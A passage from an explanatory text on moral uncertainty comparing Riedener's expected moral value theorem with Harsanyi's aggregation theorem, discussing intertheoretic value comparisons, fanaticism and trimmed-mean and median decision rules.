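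Riedener's hypotheses are *axiologies*, theories about which outcomes and prospects are better than others. His argument, which he first presented in his thesis, *Maximising Expected Value Under Axiological Uncertainty* (2015), uses state-dependent utility theory. In Savage's theory, the utility of an outcome doesn't depend on the state of the world, so if a hike is better in sunshine than in rain, "hiking in sunshine" and "hiking in rain" must be separate outcomes. But Savage's theory requires preferences about acts that lead to any outcome in any state, including a hike in the rain on a sunny day. State-dependent theory avoids this by treating "hiking" as one outcome whose utility depends on the weather. This suits uncertainty about value, because if the states are hypotheses, an outcome such as an animal's recovery will have different values in different states.

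The drawback is that probabilities become harder to infer from preferences. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proposed measuring someone's credence in rain by the smallest guaranteed sum she would accept in exchange for a bet that pays £1 if it rains. If that sum is 25p, her credence is 0.25. But if money is less useful to her on rainy days, she may accept 25p even though she thinks rain quite likely.

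The economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler dealt with this problem in 1980 with rankings of two kinds of prospect. When we apply their approach to hypotheses, a *conditional prospect* assigns an outcome, or probabilities of outcomes, to each hypothesis. One example is that a person will suffer if H1 is correct and an animal will suffer if H2 is correct. The agent ranks conditional prospects using her own credences. A *joint prospect* also specifies how probable the hypotheses are. For example, H1 and H2 might each have a probability of one half, and under either hypothesis the person and the animal might be equally likely to be the one who suffers, so that each of the four combinations of hypothesis and outcome has a probability of one quarter. The agent ranks joint prospects on the supposition that the stated probabilities are right.

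*An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty* (2020), an article by Riedener, contains the Expected Moral Value Theorem. Its conditions are:

- Each hypothesis satisfies the vNM axioms, and does not rank all prospects as equally good.
- The agent's ranking of conditional prospects satisfies the vNM axioms, and she is not indifferent between all of them.
- Her ranking of joint prospects satisfies the vNM axioms and a Pareto condition. If two joint prospects give the hypotheses the same probabilities, and one is at least as good on every hypothesis with positive probability and better on some, then it is better overall. If they are equally good on every such hypothesis, they are equally good overall.
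- The two rankings are consistent. Take two joint prospects that give every hypothesis a positive probability and differ only in what happens if one particular hypothesis is correct. If we delete the probabilities of the hypotheses, we get two conditional prospects, and the agent must rank these the same way. (An exception covers hypotheses in which she has no credence.)

If these conditions hold, there are credences p₁ to pₙ and value functions G₁ to Gₙ such that the agent ranks each conditional prospect X by

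p₁G₁(X) + p₂G₂(X) + … + pₙGₙ(X),

where Gᵢ(X) is the expected value, on hypothesis i, of what X leads to if that hypothesis is correct. The credences are unique. We can rescale the value functions, but only all together, with the same k and c for each, so they share a unit.

The proof treats each combination of a hypothesis and an outcome as a single outcome. The vNM axioms for joint prospects supply a utility for every combination, and the Pareto condition ensures that, within each hypothesis, these utilities rank prospects as the hypothesis does. The conditional prospects have their own utilities, and the consistency condition implies that, for each hypothesis, these differ from the first set only by a constant and a positive factor. Rescaled to add up to one, the factors are the agent's credences. The theorem excludes nihilism, on which all prospects are equally good, because such a hypothesis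 never favours one option over another, so the agent's credence in it can't be inferred from any ranking of options.

Riedener's Pareto condition is agreement in expectation, the weaker of the two tests distinguished by the bet in the previous section. In Harsanyi's setting, a condition of this kind causes a problem when people have different probabilities for the facts. Mongin and Pivato's sketch of the proof helps explain why the problem doesn't arise for hypotheses. With two possible states, the observer's expected utility for an option has two terms, one for each state. The weighted sum of two people's expected utilities has four terms, one for each combination of person and state. If both people have positive weight, the two expressions can be equal for every option only if the four terms reduce to two, which requires the people to have the same probabilities or the same utilities.

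When an agent is uncertain between two hypotheses, her expectation has four terms, because the value of an option depends both on the facts and on which hypothesis is correct. These four terms don't have to reduce to two, so her probabilities for the facts can vary with the hypothesis, as they did for the angel's box. Harsanyi's observer can't expand her two terms in the same way, because there is no further fact about whether Ann or Ben is the correct person.

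### Separating credence from scale

Riedener illustrates the theorem with someone deciding whether to become a vegan. She thinks that becoming one would increase animal welfare by some amount and reduce human welfare by 60% of that amount. Animal welfare is as valuable as human welfare on H1 and half as valuable on H2.

To find the scale of each hypothesis, she considers joint prospects. She judges that if H1 and H2 were equally probable, it would be equally bad to have a person killed if H1 is correct or if H2 is correct. A human death therefore has the same disvalue on both hypotheses. She then considers conditional prospects, using her own credences, and judges it equally bad to have two people killed if H1 is correct or one person killed if H2 is correct. Since the disvalue of each death is the same, she must consider H2 twice as probable as H1, so her credences are 1/3 in H1 and 2/3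 in H2.

If the gain in animal welfare is worth 1 on H1, becoming a vegan is worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 on H1 and 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 on H2. Its expected value is 1/3 × 0.4 − 2/3 × 0.1 = 1/15, so she should become a vegan, even though she thinks this is probably the worse option.

Without the joint prospects, she would know only that H2 has twice the weight of H1. The weight of a hypothesis is its credence multiplied by its scale, so different combinations of credence and scale can produce the same weights.

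| | Credences in H1 and H2 | Scales of H1 and H2 | Weights of H1 and H2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scales | 1/3 and 2/3 | 1 and 1 | 1/3 and 2/3 |
| Equal credences | 1/2 and 1/2 | 2/3 and 4/3 | 1/3 and 2/3 |

Both rows rank conditional prospects the same way, and both favour becoming a vegan. The agent's response to new evidence would not distinguish them either. If she learns something that favours H1, Bayes' rule multiplies the ratio of her credences, and therefore the ratio of the weights, by the same factor in both rows. The rows differ in what would justify them. Justifying a credence of 2/3 in H2 requires better arguments for H2 than for H1, while justifying the row with equal credences requires a reason to think that a death is twice as bad if H2 is correct.

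Harsanyi's theorem can't divide weights in this way. Ann's weight of 0.1 reflects both the unit of her utility function and how much the observer favours her, and none of the observer's prospects varies one while keeping the other fixed. The agent can vary the probability that H1 is correct in a joint prospect and see how her ranking changes. The observer has nothing similar to vary, because people don't have probabilities of being correct.

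### What the axioms exclude

A cautious agent might want to avoid very bad results more than expected choiceworthiness allows. She can do this by taking square roots, which makes a gain count for less the higher the starting point. She can apply the root at either of two stages, and each conflicts with a different condition of the theorem.

The square-root rule in the previous section took the root of every final value before averaging. It satisfies independence, since it maximises the expectation of a fixed quantity, but it violates the Pareto condition. For example, one option might be worth 4 for certain on every hypothesis, while another gives an even chance of 10 or 0 on each. The gamble is better on every hypothesis because its expected value is 5, but the rule ranks the safe option higher, with a score of √4 = 2 against 0.5 × √10 ≈ 1.58 for the gamble.

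She can avoid this by finding the expected value on each hypothesis, taking the root of each result, and then averaging across hypotheses. The gamble now scores √5 ≈ 2.24 and beats the safe option. But she might instead face options A and B from the earlier table, with a credence of one half in each hypothesis.

| Option | Expected value on H1 | Expected value on H2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 1.58 |
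| B | 0 | 10 | 1.58 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 5 | 5 | 2.24 |

The coin toss is better than either option alone, which independence forbids. Raising A's value on H1 to 11 produces a conflict with the axiom exactly as worded above. A then scores 1.66 and is better than B, so independence requires A to be better than an even lottery between A and B. But the lottery scores 2.29, so it is better than A.

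Caution doesn't really explain this preference. A is worth 10 or 0 with equal probability, depending on which hypothesis is correct. The coin toss is also worth 10 or 0 with equal probability, so it is no safer. Once the coin has landed, the agent is left with A or B, each of which she rates lower than another toss. With people, tossing a coin gives both Ann and Ben a chance, which is the basis of the economist Peter Diamond's objection to Harsanyi. A hypothesis gains nothing from having a chance, so independence is easier to defend for hypotheses. Riedener accepts that the appeal of cautious rules could instead count against independence.

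Gracely's rule of following the most probable hypothesis violates dominance. An obvious repair is to use the Pareto condition to break ties when that hypothesis ranks options equally, but *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty* shows that the repaired rule violates continuity. Suppose H1 has a credence of 2/3 and H2 a credence of 1/3. Option a is worth 10 on both hypotheses, b is worth 10 on H1 and 0 on H2, and c is worth 0 on both. The repaired rule ranks a above b and b above c. By continuity, some gamble between a and c must be better than b. But the rule ranks b above every such gamble, because any chance of c lowers the gamble's value on H1 below 10. Choosing b over a 99.9% chance of a, with c otherwise, gives up 9.99 on H2 to gain 0.01 on H1.

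### Whether vNM utility measures what matters

Harsanyi thought his theorem supported utilitarianism. Fleurbaey and Mongin report in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (2016) that Sen considered it "primarily a representation theorem", with little to do with utilitarianism proper. He objected that utilitarianism adds up welfare, and nothing in the theorem connects welfare with vNM utility.

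Suppose Ann prefers $500 for certain to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. Her vNM utility function then satisfies

U(1000) − U(500) < U(500) − U(0).

Mongin and Pivato explain that this comparison only restates Ann's preference for the sure sum over the gamble. It doesn't show that the first $500 does more for her welfare than the second, since she may simply dislike risk. If U is positive, ranking lotteries by the cube of their expected utility gives the same order as ranking them by U, but a difference that is larger than another in U can be smaller when measured in cubes. The vNM functions are special only because they let us calculate a gamble's utility by averaging the utilities of its outcomes.

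Suppose each person with welfare w has vNM utility √w. With equal weights, the observer maximises the sum of the square roots. For two people, welfare levels of 16 and 0 give a sum of 4, and levels of 4 and 9 give 5. So she prefers the second distribution, although its total welfare is 13 and the first's is 16. She therefore satisfies all of Harsanyi's conditions without being a utilitarian.

The objection became well known through a survey by the economist John Weymark, *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991). Fleurbaey and Mongin add that economists who rejected utilitarianism anyway tended to accept Sen's argument without examining it further. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark credits the philosophers John Broome and Mathias Risse with pointing out a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored.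 He doubts that this feature rescues Harsanyi's conclusion.

There are two main replies. Mongin and Pivato point out that the objection shows only that vNM utility might not measure welfare. Showing that it doesn't would take a further argument, and extra axioms could still connect the two. The philosopher Hilary Greaves goes further in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism* (2016), arguing that terms such as "well-being" never referred to one precise quantity. If so, we can't ask whether vNM utility matches the true quantity of well-being, and Harsanyi has done as much as anyone could coherently demand.

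The same gap can appear within a hypothesis. Riedener imagines a theory that assigns values to outcomes but ranks prospects by the expected square root of value. If a prospect offers an even chance of 1 or 0, then on this theory raising the 0 to 1 improves it exactly as much as raising the 1 to 4, although the second increase seems three times as large. Riedener closes the gap by defining two differences in value as the same size if they count equally in the theory's ranking of prospects, which makes the two increases equal. He calls this an *explication*, a precise meaning chosen for a vague notion, and grants that other choices are possible. One could, for instance, measure value by how a theory weighs goods at different times.

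The definition is less objectionable here than it would be for people. Utilitarianism is a view about welfare, so replacing welfare with another quantity changes the view. The agent, however, consults a hypothesis to learn which options are better if it is correct, and her options include gambles. If she were certain of the square-root theory, she ought to rank gambles by the expected square root. So the square roots are the numbers she needs to calculate her expectation, whether or not we call them values.

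Riedener also defines comparisons between hypotheses in this way. A difference on H1 is as large as a difference on H2 if the two count equally in the correct ranking of joint prospects. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli objects that this definition assumes that one should maximise expected value. Riedener replies that it assumes much less, because Independence and the Pareto condition already exclude rules like the two with square roots. The definition excludes only the possibility that one hypothesis always counts for more than its credence and values warrant.

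He is right that the axioms account for most of the result. But the remaining possibility matters for people, because we can ask whether an observer gives Ann too much weight, and answering that requires a moral argument. If we accept Riedener's definition, we can't ask the same question about a hypothesis, because any extra weight counts as part of its scale.

### Hypotheses that violate the axioms

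The theorem covers only hypotheses that satisfy the vNM axioms, and many plausible ones don't. Riedener considers completeness the most serious problem. On many views of welfare, a successful musician's life is neither better nor worse than a successful lawyer's, and the two are not exactly equal either. If they were equal, a slightly better version of the musician's life, with one more successful serenade in place of an evening with a migraine, would have to be better than the lawyer's, but it seems it need not be.

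A hypothesis violates continuity if it ranks any gain in wellbeing above any amount of beauty, or if it gives no weight to probabilities below some threshold. It violates independence if it includes certain kinds of risk aversion.

Riedener thinks that hypotheses of the last two kinds are less plausible, and that we can often reconcile them with the axioms by describing outcomes in more detail. If a hypothesis implies that it matters whether someone had a fair chance, then losing after a fair chance and losing without one are different outcomes, and the apparent violation may disappear. More detailed descriptions don't help with incompleteness, so he turns to theorems that don't need the completeness axiom.

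An agent can't ignore a hypothesis that violates an axiom if she has some credence in it. Some joint prospects make that hypothesis certain, and she should rank those prospects as the hypothesis does. Her overall ranking will therefore generally violate the axiom too. Riedener concludes that, because it is reasonable to have some credence in hypotheses that violate the axioms, it is reasonable to violate the axioms oneself. He calls this conclusion gloomy. Uncertainty about whether the axioms are correct is then enough to show that they do not apply to every rational agent.

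Harsanyi's theorem also fails if people's preferences violate the axioms, but there may be a remedy. If Ann's preferences are intransitive because she is confused, an official could reasonably use the preferences she would have if she thought more clearly. This does not work for hypotheses, because a hypothesis altered to satisfy the axioms is a different hypothesis, and the agent still has credence in the original.

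### Prospects that no one faces

Riedener's theorem requires the agent to rank some very artificial prospects, such as an act that helps an animal if one theory of value is correct and a person if another is. No ordinary act does this. Riedener replies that such an act is at least conceivable, since a trustworthy demon who knows the correct theory could build a button that has this effect. Heloise's box was a prospect of this kind, and it was obvious what she should do. So it seems reasonable to expect a theory of choice under uncertainty to cover these cases.

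Joint prospects are stranger still, because two of them can differ in how probable the hypotheses are. For example, the agent has to compare helping an animal when H1 is certain with helping it when H2 is certain. Riedener accepts that nobody could face this choice but thinks the comparison still makes sense. If helping an animal is more valuable on H1 than on H2, then helping it seems better when H1 is certain than when H2 is. To explain what the stated probabilities mean, he imagines that God determined the correct theory with a quantum device whose chances we know, and that the agent's credences match these chances.

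This second story is harder to accept than the demon's button. Many philosophers think that fundamental moral truths could not have been different. If so, no device could have determined them, and it is unclear what the agent is judging when she imagines one that did. The story is easier to understand if the hypotheses concern her own values, since the demanding job in the previous section actually changed the probability that she would become ambitious.

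In an actual decision, her credences in fundamental moral theories are the same whichever option she takes, so she needs only the weights. She needs the imagined cases only to divide each weight into a credence and a scale. In the vegan example, this division depended only on her judgment that a death would be equally bad on H1 and H2 if they were equally probable. Riedener suggests that she might accept this because it is the simplest assumption. But someone with the same weights who thought a death twice as bad on H2 would have different credences and still make the same choices.

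## Weights and units: the utilitarian sum and expected choiceworthiness

The utilitarian sum and expected choiceworthiness have the same form, with people's weights in one and credences in the other. Credences have to sum to one and people's weights don't, but this difference is unimportant because dividing everyone's weight by the total makes the weights sum to one without changing the ranking. If the two people in the table of four options each have a weight of 1/2 instead of 1, every total is halved and C is still the best. The important difference between the two kinds of weight is what makes a weight the right one.

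### Credences and equal weights

Credences should follow the evidence. Suppose the agent with a credence of 0.7 in H1 reads an argument that she thinks is twice as likely to survive scrutiny if H1 is correct as if H2 is. If the argument survives, Bayes' rule changes her odds from 7:3 to 14:3, so her credence in H1 rises to about 0.82 and A's expectation rises from 7 to about 8.2. Fairness to H2 gives her no reason to keep her credence in it at 0.3.

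Equal weights for people express *impartiality*, the idea that a gain of a given size matters equally whoever receives it. They aren't estimates of anything. An official who learns that Ann is in more pain than he thought should change his estimate of her utility, but not the weight he gives it. If he gave Ben extra weight because of Ben's religion, he would be discriminating against Ann. But an agent who has a credence of 0.001 in the view that only aristocrats matter isn't discriminating against that view, and she would be foolish to give it the same credence as its rivals.

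An agent can also be uncertain how much weight people should have. In the carbon tax example, suppose that future people count as much as present people under H1 and a fifth as much under H2, and that the two hypotheses agree about the value of present people's welfare. With credences of 0.7 in H1 and 0.3 in H2, the government's calculation gives future people a weight of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. If the tax lowers present people's welfare by 8 units and raises future people's by 10, its expected choiceworthiness is 0.76 × 10 − 8 = −0.4, so the government should reject it. Because the 0.76 combines moral weights with probabilities, no one in the government has to believe that a future person matters 0.76 times as much as a present one, which is false under both hypotheses.

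### The impartial observer

Harsanyi's other argument for utilitarianism, which he first gave in 1953, makes people look much more like hypotheses. An observer judges a society as though she had an equal chance of being each of its n members, with that member's tastes as well as their circumstances. If she maximises expected utility, she ranks each option X by

(1/n)u₁(X) + (1/n)u₂(X) + … + (1/n)uₙ(X).

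If n is the same for every option, this gives the same ranking as the utilitarian sum with equal weights. For the two people in the table, C is best with 6, as it is for an agent evenly split between H1 and H2.

The observer imagines not knowing who she is, so each person becomes a hypothesis about her identity. Harsanyi stipulates that each hypothesis has probability 1/n, because an observer who favoured her own position would be biased. This probability is not based on evidence, since a real observer knows who she is, and even one with amnesia might find clues that she was probably Ann. Harsanyi therefore assumes impartiality and expresses it as a probability. The observer also has to judge whether being Ann in one situation is better than being Ben in another, so the argument relies on interpersonal comparisons and can't supply them.

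### Splitting a hypothesis and adding a person

Suppose the agent notices that H1 has two versions, which differ in their philosophical foundations but value every option identically. The versions have to share H1's credence of 0.7. If each gets 0.35, the expectation of A is

0.35 × 10 + 0.35 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7,

the same as before. Dividing the 0.7 unequally would make no difference, and C's expectation would still be 6.

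Now suppose the columns are people, and a third person, Amy, has the same utilities as Ann. The totals for A, B, C and D become 20, 10, 18 and 15, so A beats C, which led 12 to 10 with two people. Requiring the weights to sum to one doesn't prevent this, because with a weight of 1/3 each, A has about 6.7 and C has 6. Amy is another person who stands to gain, and an official who counted her and Ann as one because they have the same tastes would leave one of them out.

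Harsanyi's observer agrees with the official, since she has a 2/3 chance of being someone with Ann's utilities in the larger society. An agent uncertain about value must not count theories this way, because if she divided her credence equally among the theories in a textbook, she might have to act differently whenever a new edition split one theory into two equivalent versions.

Gracely's rule of acting on the most probable theory fails this test. With credences of 0.7 in H1 and 0.3 in H2, the rule selects A, as H1 recommends. But if H1 is split into three equivalent versions with a credence of about 0.23 each, H2 becomes the most probable hypothesis and the rule selects B. A defender of the rule could merge hypotheses that value every option identically. However, versions of H1 that differed very slightly on one unimportant option would still count separately, and the rule would again select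 B.

### Learning which hypothesis is correct

Suppose the agent can find out which hypothesis is correct before she chooses. There is a 70% chance that she will learn that it is H1 and choose A, and a 30% chance that she will learn that it is H2 and choose B. Either way she gets an option worth 10, so her expectation rises from 7 to 10, and she should be willing to give up as much as 3 units to find out. In general, the expectation with full information is

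p₁ × (the best score on H1) + … + pₙ × (the best score on Hn),

which is never lower than the highest expectation she can have without it.

Less reliable information can also be valuable. Suppose an adviser identifies the correct hypothesis 80% of the time, whichever it is. If he favours H1, the agent's credence in H1 rises to about 0.90 and she chooses A. If he favours H2, it falls to about 0.37 and she chooses B. She picks the right option 80% of the time, so her expectation is 8 and his advice is worth 1 unit. If he were right only 60% of the time, her credence in H1 would be about 0.61 even after he favoured H2. She would then choose A whatever he said, so his advice would be worthless. Moral research is valuable in the same way, and MacAskill and colleagues devote a chapter to moral information.

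Nothing corresponds to this for people who all exist. Learning more about Ann's and Ben's utilities, or about the effects of his options, may help the official choose. But once he knows all this, he can't discover that Ann is the correct person. The highest possible total is still 12. Ann's and Ben's best results add up to 20, but no option gives both of them 10.

If Harsanyi's observer learned who she was, she would choose A if she was Ann and B if she was Ben. Her expectation would rise from 6 to 10, but the society's total would fall from 12 to 10. So the argument works only if she doesn't find out. An agent who is uncertain about value has no such reason to remain ignorant.

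### How much depends on the unit

These calculations assume that H1 and H2 share a unit. Multiplying all of H2's scores by a positive number k leaves H2 itself unchanged but changes the expectations. With credences of 0.7 in H1 and 0.3 in H2, the expectations are 7 for A, 3k for B, 4.2 + 1.8k for C and 3.5 + 1.5k for D.

| Option | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 12 |
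| C | 6 | 7.8 | 11.4 |
| D | 5 | 6.5 | 9.5 |

A is best when k is below about 1.56, C is best from there to 3.5, and B is best above 3.5. Multiplying H2's scale by k has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying the odds in favour of H2 by k. So an agent who has precise credences but no idea of k knows hardly more about what to do than one who has no idea of her credences.

Adding a constant to all of a hypothesis's scores doesn't change the ranking of options. If we add 100 to each of H2's scores, for example, every option's expectation rises by 30. So expected choiceworthiness, like the utilitarian sum, requires comparing differences but not levels. But if the official's choice determines whether Amy will exist, the zero point of her scale also matters to the sum, because it determines whether her life adds to the total or subtracts from it.

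The choice of unit matters just as much for people. If Ann and Ben have equal weights and we multiply Ben's utilities by k, C is best only when k is between 2/3 and 3/2. In both problems the answer depends on k, so we need to know what could make one value of k correct.

### Comparing people and comparing hypotheses

There is plausibly a fact about how one person's experiences compare with another's. Ann's headache may hurt more than Ben's, even if nobody can measure the difference exactly, and we have evidence about it from how they behave and how similar their nervous systems are. Hypotheses have no experiences, so it is less clear what fact a comparison between them could describe, and Gracely and other sceptics conclude that there is none.

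In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Tarsney uses an agent evenly divided between utilitarianism and a view that absolutely prohibits killing the innocent to illustrate the problem. Suppose someone claims that, given her uncertainty, she should kill one person only if doing so saves at least seven others. It is hard to see what could show that the threshold is seven rather than six or twelve.

The philosopher Jacob Ross proposed working backwards from our judgments about what an uncertain agent should do. If we are confident that she should kill to save a million people but not to save two, we can infer something about how the units compare. Tarsney objects that even if these judgments were reliable, they would leave the comparison unexplained, and so would not satisfy a sceptic who doubts that any explanation is possible.

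Sepielli at one time suggested looking for options whose differences in value have the same ratios on both theories, and treating those differences as equal in size. For example, suppose that saving a person, a dog and nobody is worth 10, 5 and 0 on both theories, with each using its own unit. The method then makes the units equal. But suppose also that preserving a cathedral, a chapel and nothing is worth 2, 1 and 0 on the first theory and 6, 3 and 0 on the second. The ratios match here too, but now the method makes one unit on the first theory equal to three on the second. MacAskill pointed out that such conflicts can arise, and Sepielli abandoned the proposal. (Another approach, normalisation, rescales the theories to a common range or spread without looking at their content.)

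Tarsney proposes using what the theories have in common. His example is Clara, who is certain that the best action is the one with the best consequences and that pleasure is valuable in itself. She is unsure whether beauty is too. On theory T1 only pleasure matters, and on theory T2 both do. Let a *hedon* be a unit of pleasure, and let an *aestheton* be the amount of beauty that is worth as much as one hedon on T2. If Clara's credence in T1 is p, the expected value of an option O is

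EV(O) = hedons(O) + (1 − p) × aesthetons(O).

If p is 0.6, then an afternoon at a gallery with 4 hedons and 10 aesthetons has an expected value of 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 8. A party with 7 hedons and no aesthetons has an expected value of 7. So she should go to the gallery, even though the party is better on the theory she thinks more likely.

The same approach can connect theories that have no good in common. Clara can compare a theory on which only pleasure is valuable with one on which only knowledge is valuable if she also has some credence in a theory that includes both goods. This works only if all theories that include both agree on how much knowledge is worth a given amount of pleasure.

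Clara's comparison is in one way easier than a comparison between people. Ann's pleasure and Ben's pleasure are separate, so someone has to judge how they compare, whereas Clara considers the same pleasure under both T1 and T2. She is uncertain about beauty but, by stipulation, not about the value of pleasure, so she has no reason to think that a hedon is worth more on one theory than on the other.

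But this depends on what Clara's uncertainty is like. Tarsney imagines that she believes pleasure is the only good if there are objective moral facts. Otherwise, she believes, morality consists in pursuing whatever we happen to value, including pleasure and beauty. Pleasure is then valuable on both theories, but for very different reasons, and there is no obvious reason to think that a hedon is worth the same on each.

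He calls a group of theories with enough in common a *comparability class*, and he thinks such classes can exist outside consequentialism. His second example is David, who believes in absolute duties and applies each one whenever he thinks its conditions are more than 50% likely to hold. If David is 60% sure that he promised to do something, he must do it. He might treat moral uncertainty the same way. If he were 60% sure that the prohibition on lying covered a lie told to spare someone's feelings, he would not tell the lie. David would then be taking his uncertainty into account without calculating an expected value.

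None of this helps the agent divided between utilitarianism and the absolute prohibition on killing, and Tarsney doesn't claim that it does. He argues that the sceptics' examples can't show that hedging between moral theories is always wrong. If hedging is possible only where comparisons are, we should distinguish uncertainties that allow comparisons from those that don't, rather than factual uncertainty from moral uncertainty. This is a convincing reply to the most general form of scepticism, although many of the disagreements people find hardest are between theories with little in common.

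Riedener's view applies more widely. He is a *constructivist* about these comparisons, which means he thinks they depend on facts about uncertain agents. On his view, they result from ideal deliberation, governed by norms for forming beliefs, about what to do given one's uncertainty. This explains how comparisons are possible without positing a quantity that exists outside the theories. A similar view about people would be harder to accept. If an official's ideal deliberation concluded that Ann's pain was mild, Ann might still be right that it was agonising.

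In 2020, the philosopher Jennifer Rose Carr proposed avoiding the problem by having the agent distribute her credence over narrower normative hypotheses instead of complete moral theories. Clara, for example, might assign probabilities directly to claims about how much pleasure a particular painting is worth. This fits how most people are uncertain, since few of us have a list of complete moral theories in mind. It also makes the comparison with a society less natural, because claims about a painting's value don't resemble citizens.

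But *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons*, a reply to Carr, argues that her method doesn't solve the problem of justifying value comparisons, because that problem isn't specific to theories. In Clara's case, claims about paintings are useful only if an amount of pleasure is worth the same whichever claim is true, and this needs justification, as it did for T1 and T2. The reply argues that agents can still use Carr's method, so the objection is to her claim that it avoids the problem.

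Côté (2023), in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, raises what may be a more basic difficulty. He argues that expected choiceworthiness is undefined on reasonable and very minimal definitions of a moral theory, and that any theory of decision-making under moral uncertainty must have pathological results. Defenders of maximizing expected choiceworthiness, such as MacAskill and Ord in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018), already restrict the rule to comparable interval-scale theories, but Côté's conclusion also covers rules that need no comparisons between theories.

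Even so, any finite list of credences and scores on a common scale has a weighted average, as the table of four options does. So if Côté is right, the problem must arise before the calculation, when we represent an agent's moral uncertainty by such a list. This step is easy for existing people, because the official can use a census to find out whom to count, but there is no equivalent for moral theories.

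### Utility monsters and fanatical hypotheses

When comparisons are possible, one hypothesis may have far higher stakes than the others. Suppose we add a hypothesis H3 to the table, with a credence of 0.001. On H3, D is worth 3,000 and the other options are worth nothing. If H1 and H2 share the remaining credence in the same proportions as before, the expectation of A is 0.999 × 7 ≈ 6.99, and the expectation of D is 0.999 × 5 + 0.001 × 3,000 ≈ 8.00. The agent should then choose D, although C is better than D on both hypotheses she takes seriously. This is *fanaticism*, in which a hypothesis with low credence and very high stakes determines the decision.

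It resembles a well-known objection to utilitarianism. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a *utility monster*, a being that gains far more utility from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. If the third column is a monster that gets 3,000 from D, D totals 3,010 and C totals 12, so a utilitarian has to choose D. Since the monster has the same weight as everyone else, any gain above 2 units would be enough to make D's total higher, whereas H3 needs nearly 2,000.

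The two cases are objectionable for different reasons. If the official chooses D, the monster really does get 3,000. People object because Ann and Ben, who are separate persons, lose out and get nothing in return. If the agent chooses D because of H3, no hypothesis loses out, but there is a 99.9% chance that her sacrifice achieves nothing.

Repeating the choice doesn't help the agent. Someone who takes a thousand independent gambles, each with a 0.1% chance of success, will probably win at least one. But H3 is correct either in all of the agent's decisions or in none, so if she follows it a thousand times, there is still a 99.9% chance that every sacrifice was pointless. One could therefore favor the monster, because its gains are real, and still refuse to follow H3. One could also think that no gain to a monster justifies what happens to Ann and Ben, but that an agent should take even very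 small chances of enormous value seriously.

In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) give a formal definition of fanaticism, which they say the literature lacked. They first define a set of hypotheses as *dominant* if deleting all the other hypotheses would not change the ranking of options, and the other hypotheses by themselves would produce a different ranking.

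A dominant set is not always a problem. If two hypotheses have nearly equal credence and exactly opposite scores, a third with a credence of 0.01 can reasonably break the tie. For a number k between 0 and 0.5, a rule is therefore defined as *k-fanatical* if, whatever hypotheses and options we start with, we can add hypotheses that have a total credence of at most k and form a dominant set. A rule is *Pascalian*, after Pascal's wager, if it is k-fanatical for every such k, however small.

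Szabo and colleagues prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is Pascalian. This is because a new hypothesis, however low its credence, can outweigh everything else if the gaps between its scores are large enough. They prove the same for maximin, which ranks options only by their lowest scores.

### Trimmed means and medians

Szabo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a firefighting robot that has time for only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the room on the right. Four people live in the room on the left, and there is a 50% chance that they are still inside, so going there would save two people in expectation. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in a deontological theory that treats saving the person in immediate danger as a very strong duty.

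| | Utilitarianism (0.99) | Deontology (0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes to the right room because of a theory in which it has almost no credence. Szabo and colleagues propose two rules that would send it to the left room instead:

- The *k-trimmed mean* considers each option separately and orders the hypotheses by their scores for it. Starting from the lowest score, it discards hypotheses for as long as their total credence is at most k, and it does the same from the highest score. It then adds up the remaining scores, weighted by credence. If k is 0.1, it discards deontology for both rooms.
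- The *highest median* ranks each option by its middle score, the one with at most half of the credence on lower scores and at most half on higher ones. These are −1 for the left room and −2 for the right.

They prove that the k-trimmed mean is not fanatical for hypotheses with a total credence of k or less, but is fanatical for any limit above k. The highest median is never fanatical in their sense.

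The highest-median rule has a serious drawback. If one theory has more than half of the credence, the rule ignores all the others, however high their stakes, as Szabo and colleagues acknowledge. If condition X has a probability of 0.51 in Susan's medical case, the median score is 100 for the drug that cures X and kills patients with Y, and 99 for the drug that almost cures both. Under this rule, Susan would give the first drug, which has a 49% chance of killing her patient, to gain one point if it doesn't.

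Both rules also require more comparisons than expected choiceworthiness does, because ordering scores from different hypotheses means comparing levels. For example, X and Y might score 2 and 1 on the first of three equally probable hypotheses, 3 and 5 on the second, and 0 and 0 on the third. The medians are 2 for X and 1 for Y, so X is better. If we add 10 to both scores on the third hypothesis, the medians become 3 and 5, so Y is better, even though X and Y still score the same on that hypothesis. Szabo and colleagues avoid this by assuming that all the theories have a common zero point, but Clara's method, for example, doesn't provide one.

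They think trimming with a moderate k is probably the best compromise, but trimming can violate statewise dominance. Suppose k is 0.2 and three hypotheses have credences of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

| Option | Credence 0.2 | Credence 0.3 | Credence 0.5 | Trimmed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 11 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Y | 9 | 0 | 10 | 6.8 |

X is better than Y on the first hypothesis and equal on the other two. But 11 is X's highest score, and its hypothesis has a credence of only 0.2, so the rule discards it. Y's score of 9 is in the middle, so it counts. X therefore ranks below Y because its score on the first hypothesis is higher. Rescaling the remaining credences to sum to one would raise X's score only to 6.25. Trimming also fails the splitting test. In the original table, with k at 0.2, B has a trimmed score of 3. If H2 is split into two identical versions with a credence of 0.15 each, the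 rule discards one of them and B's score falls to 1.5.

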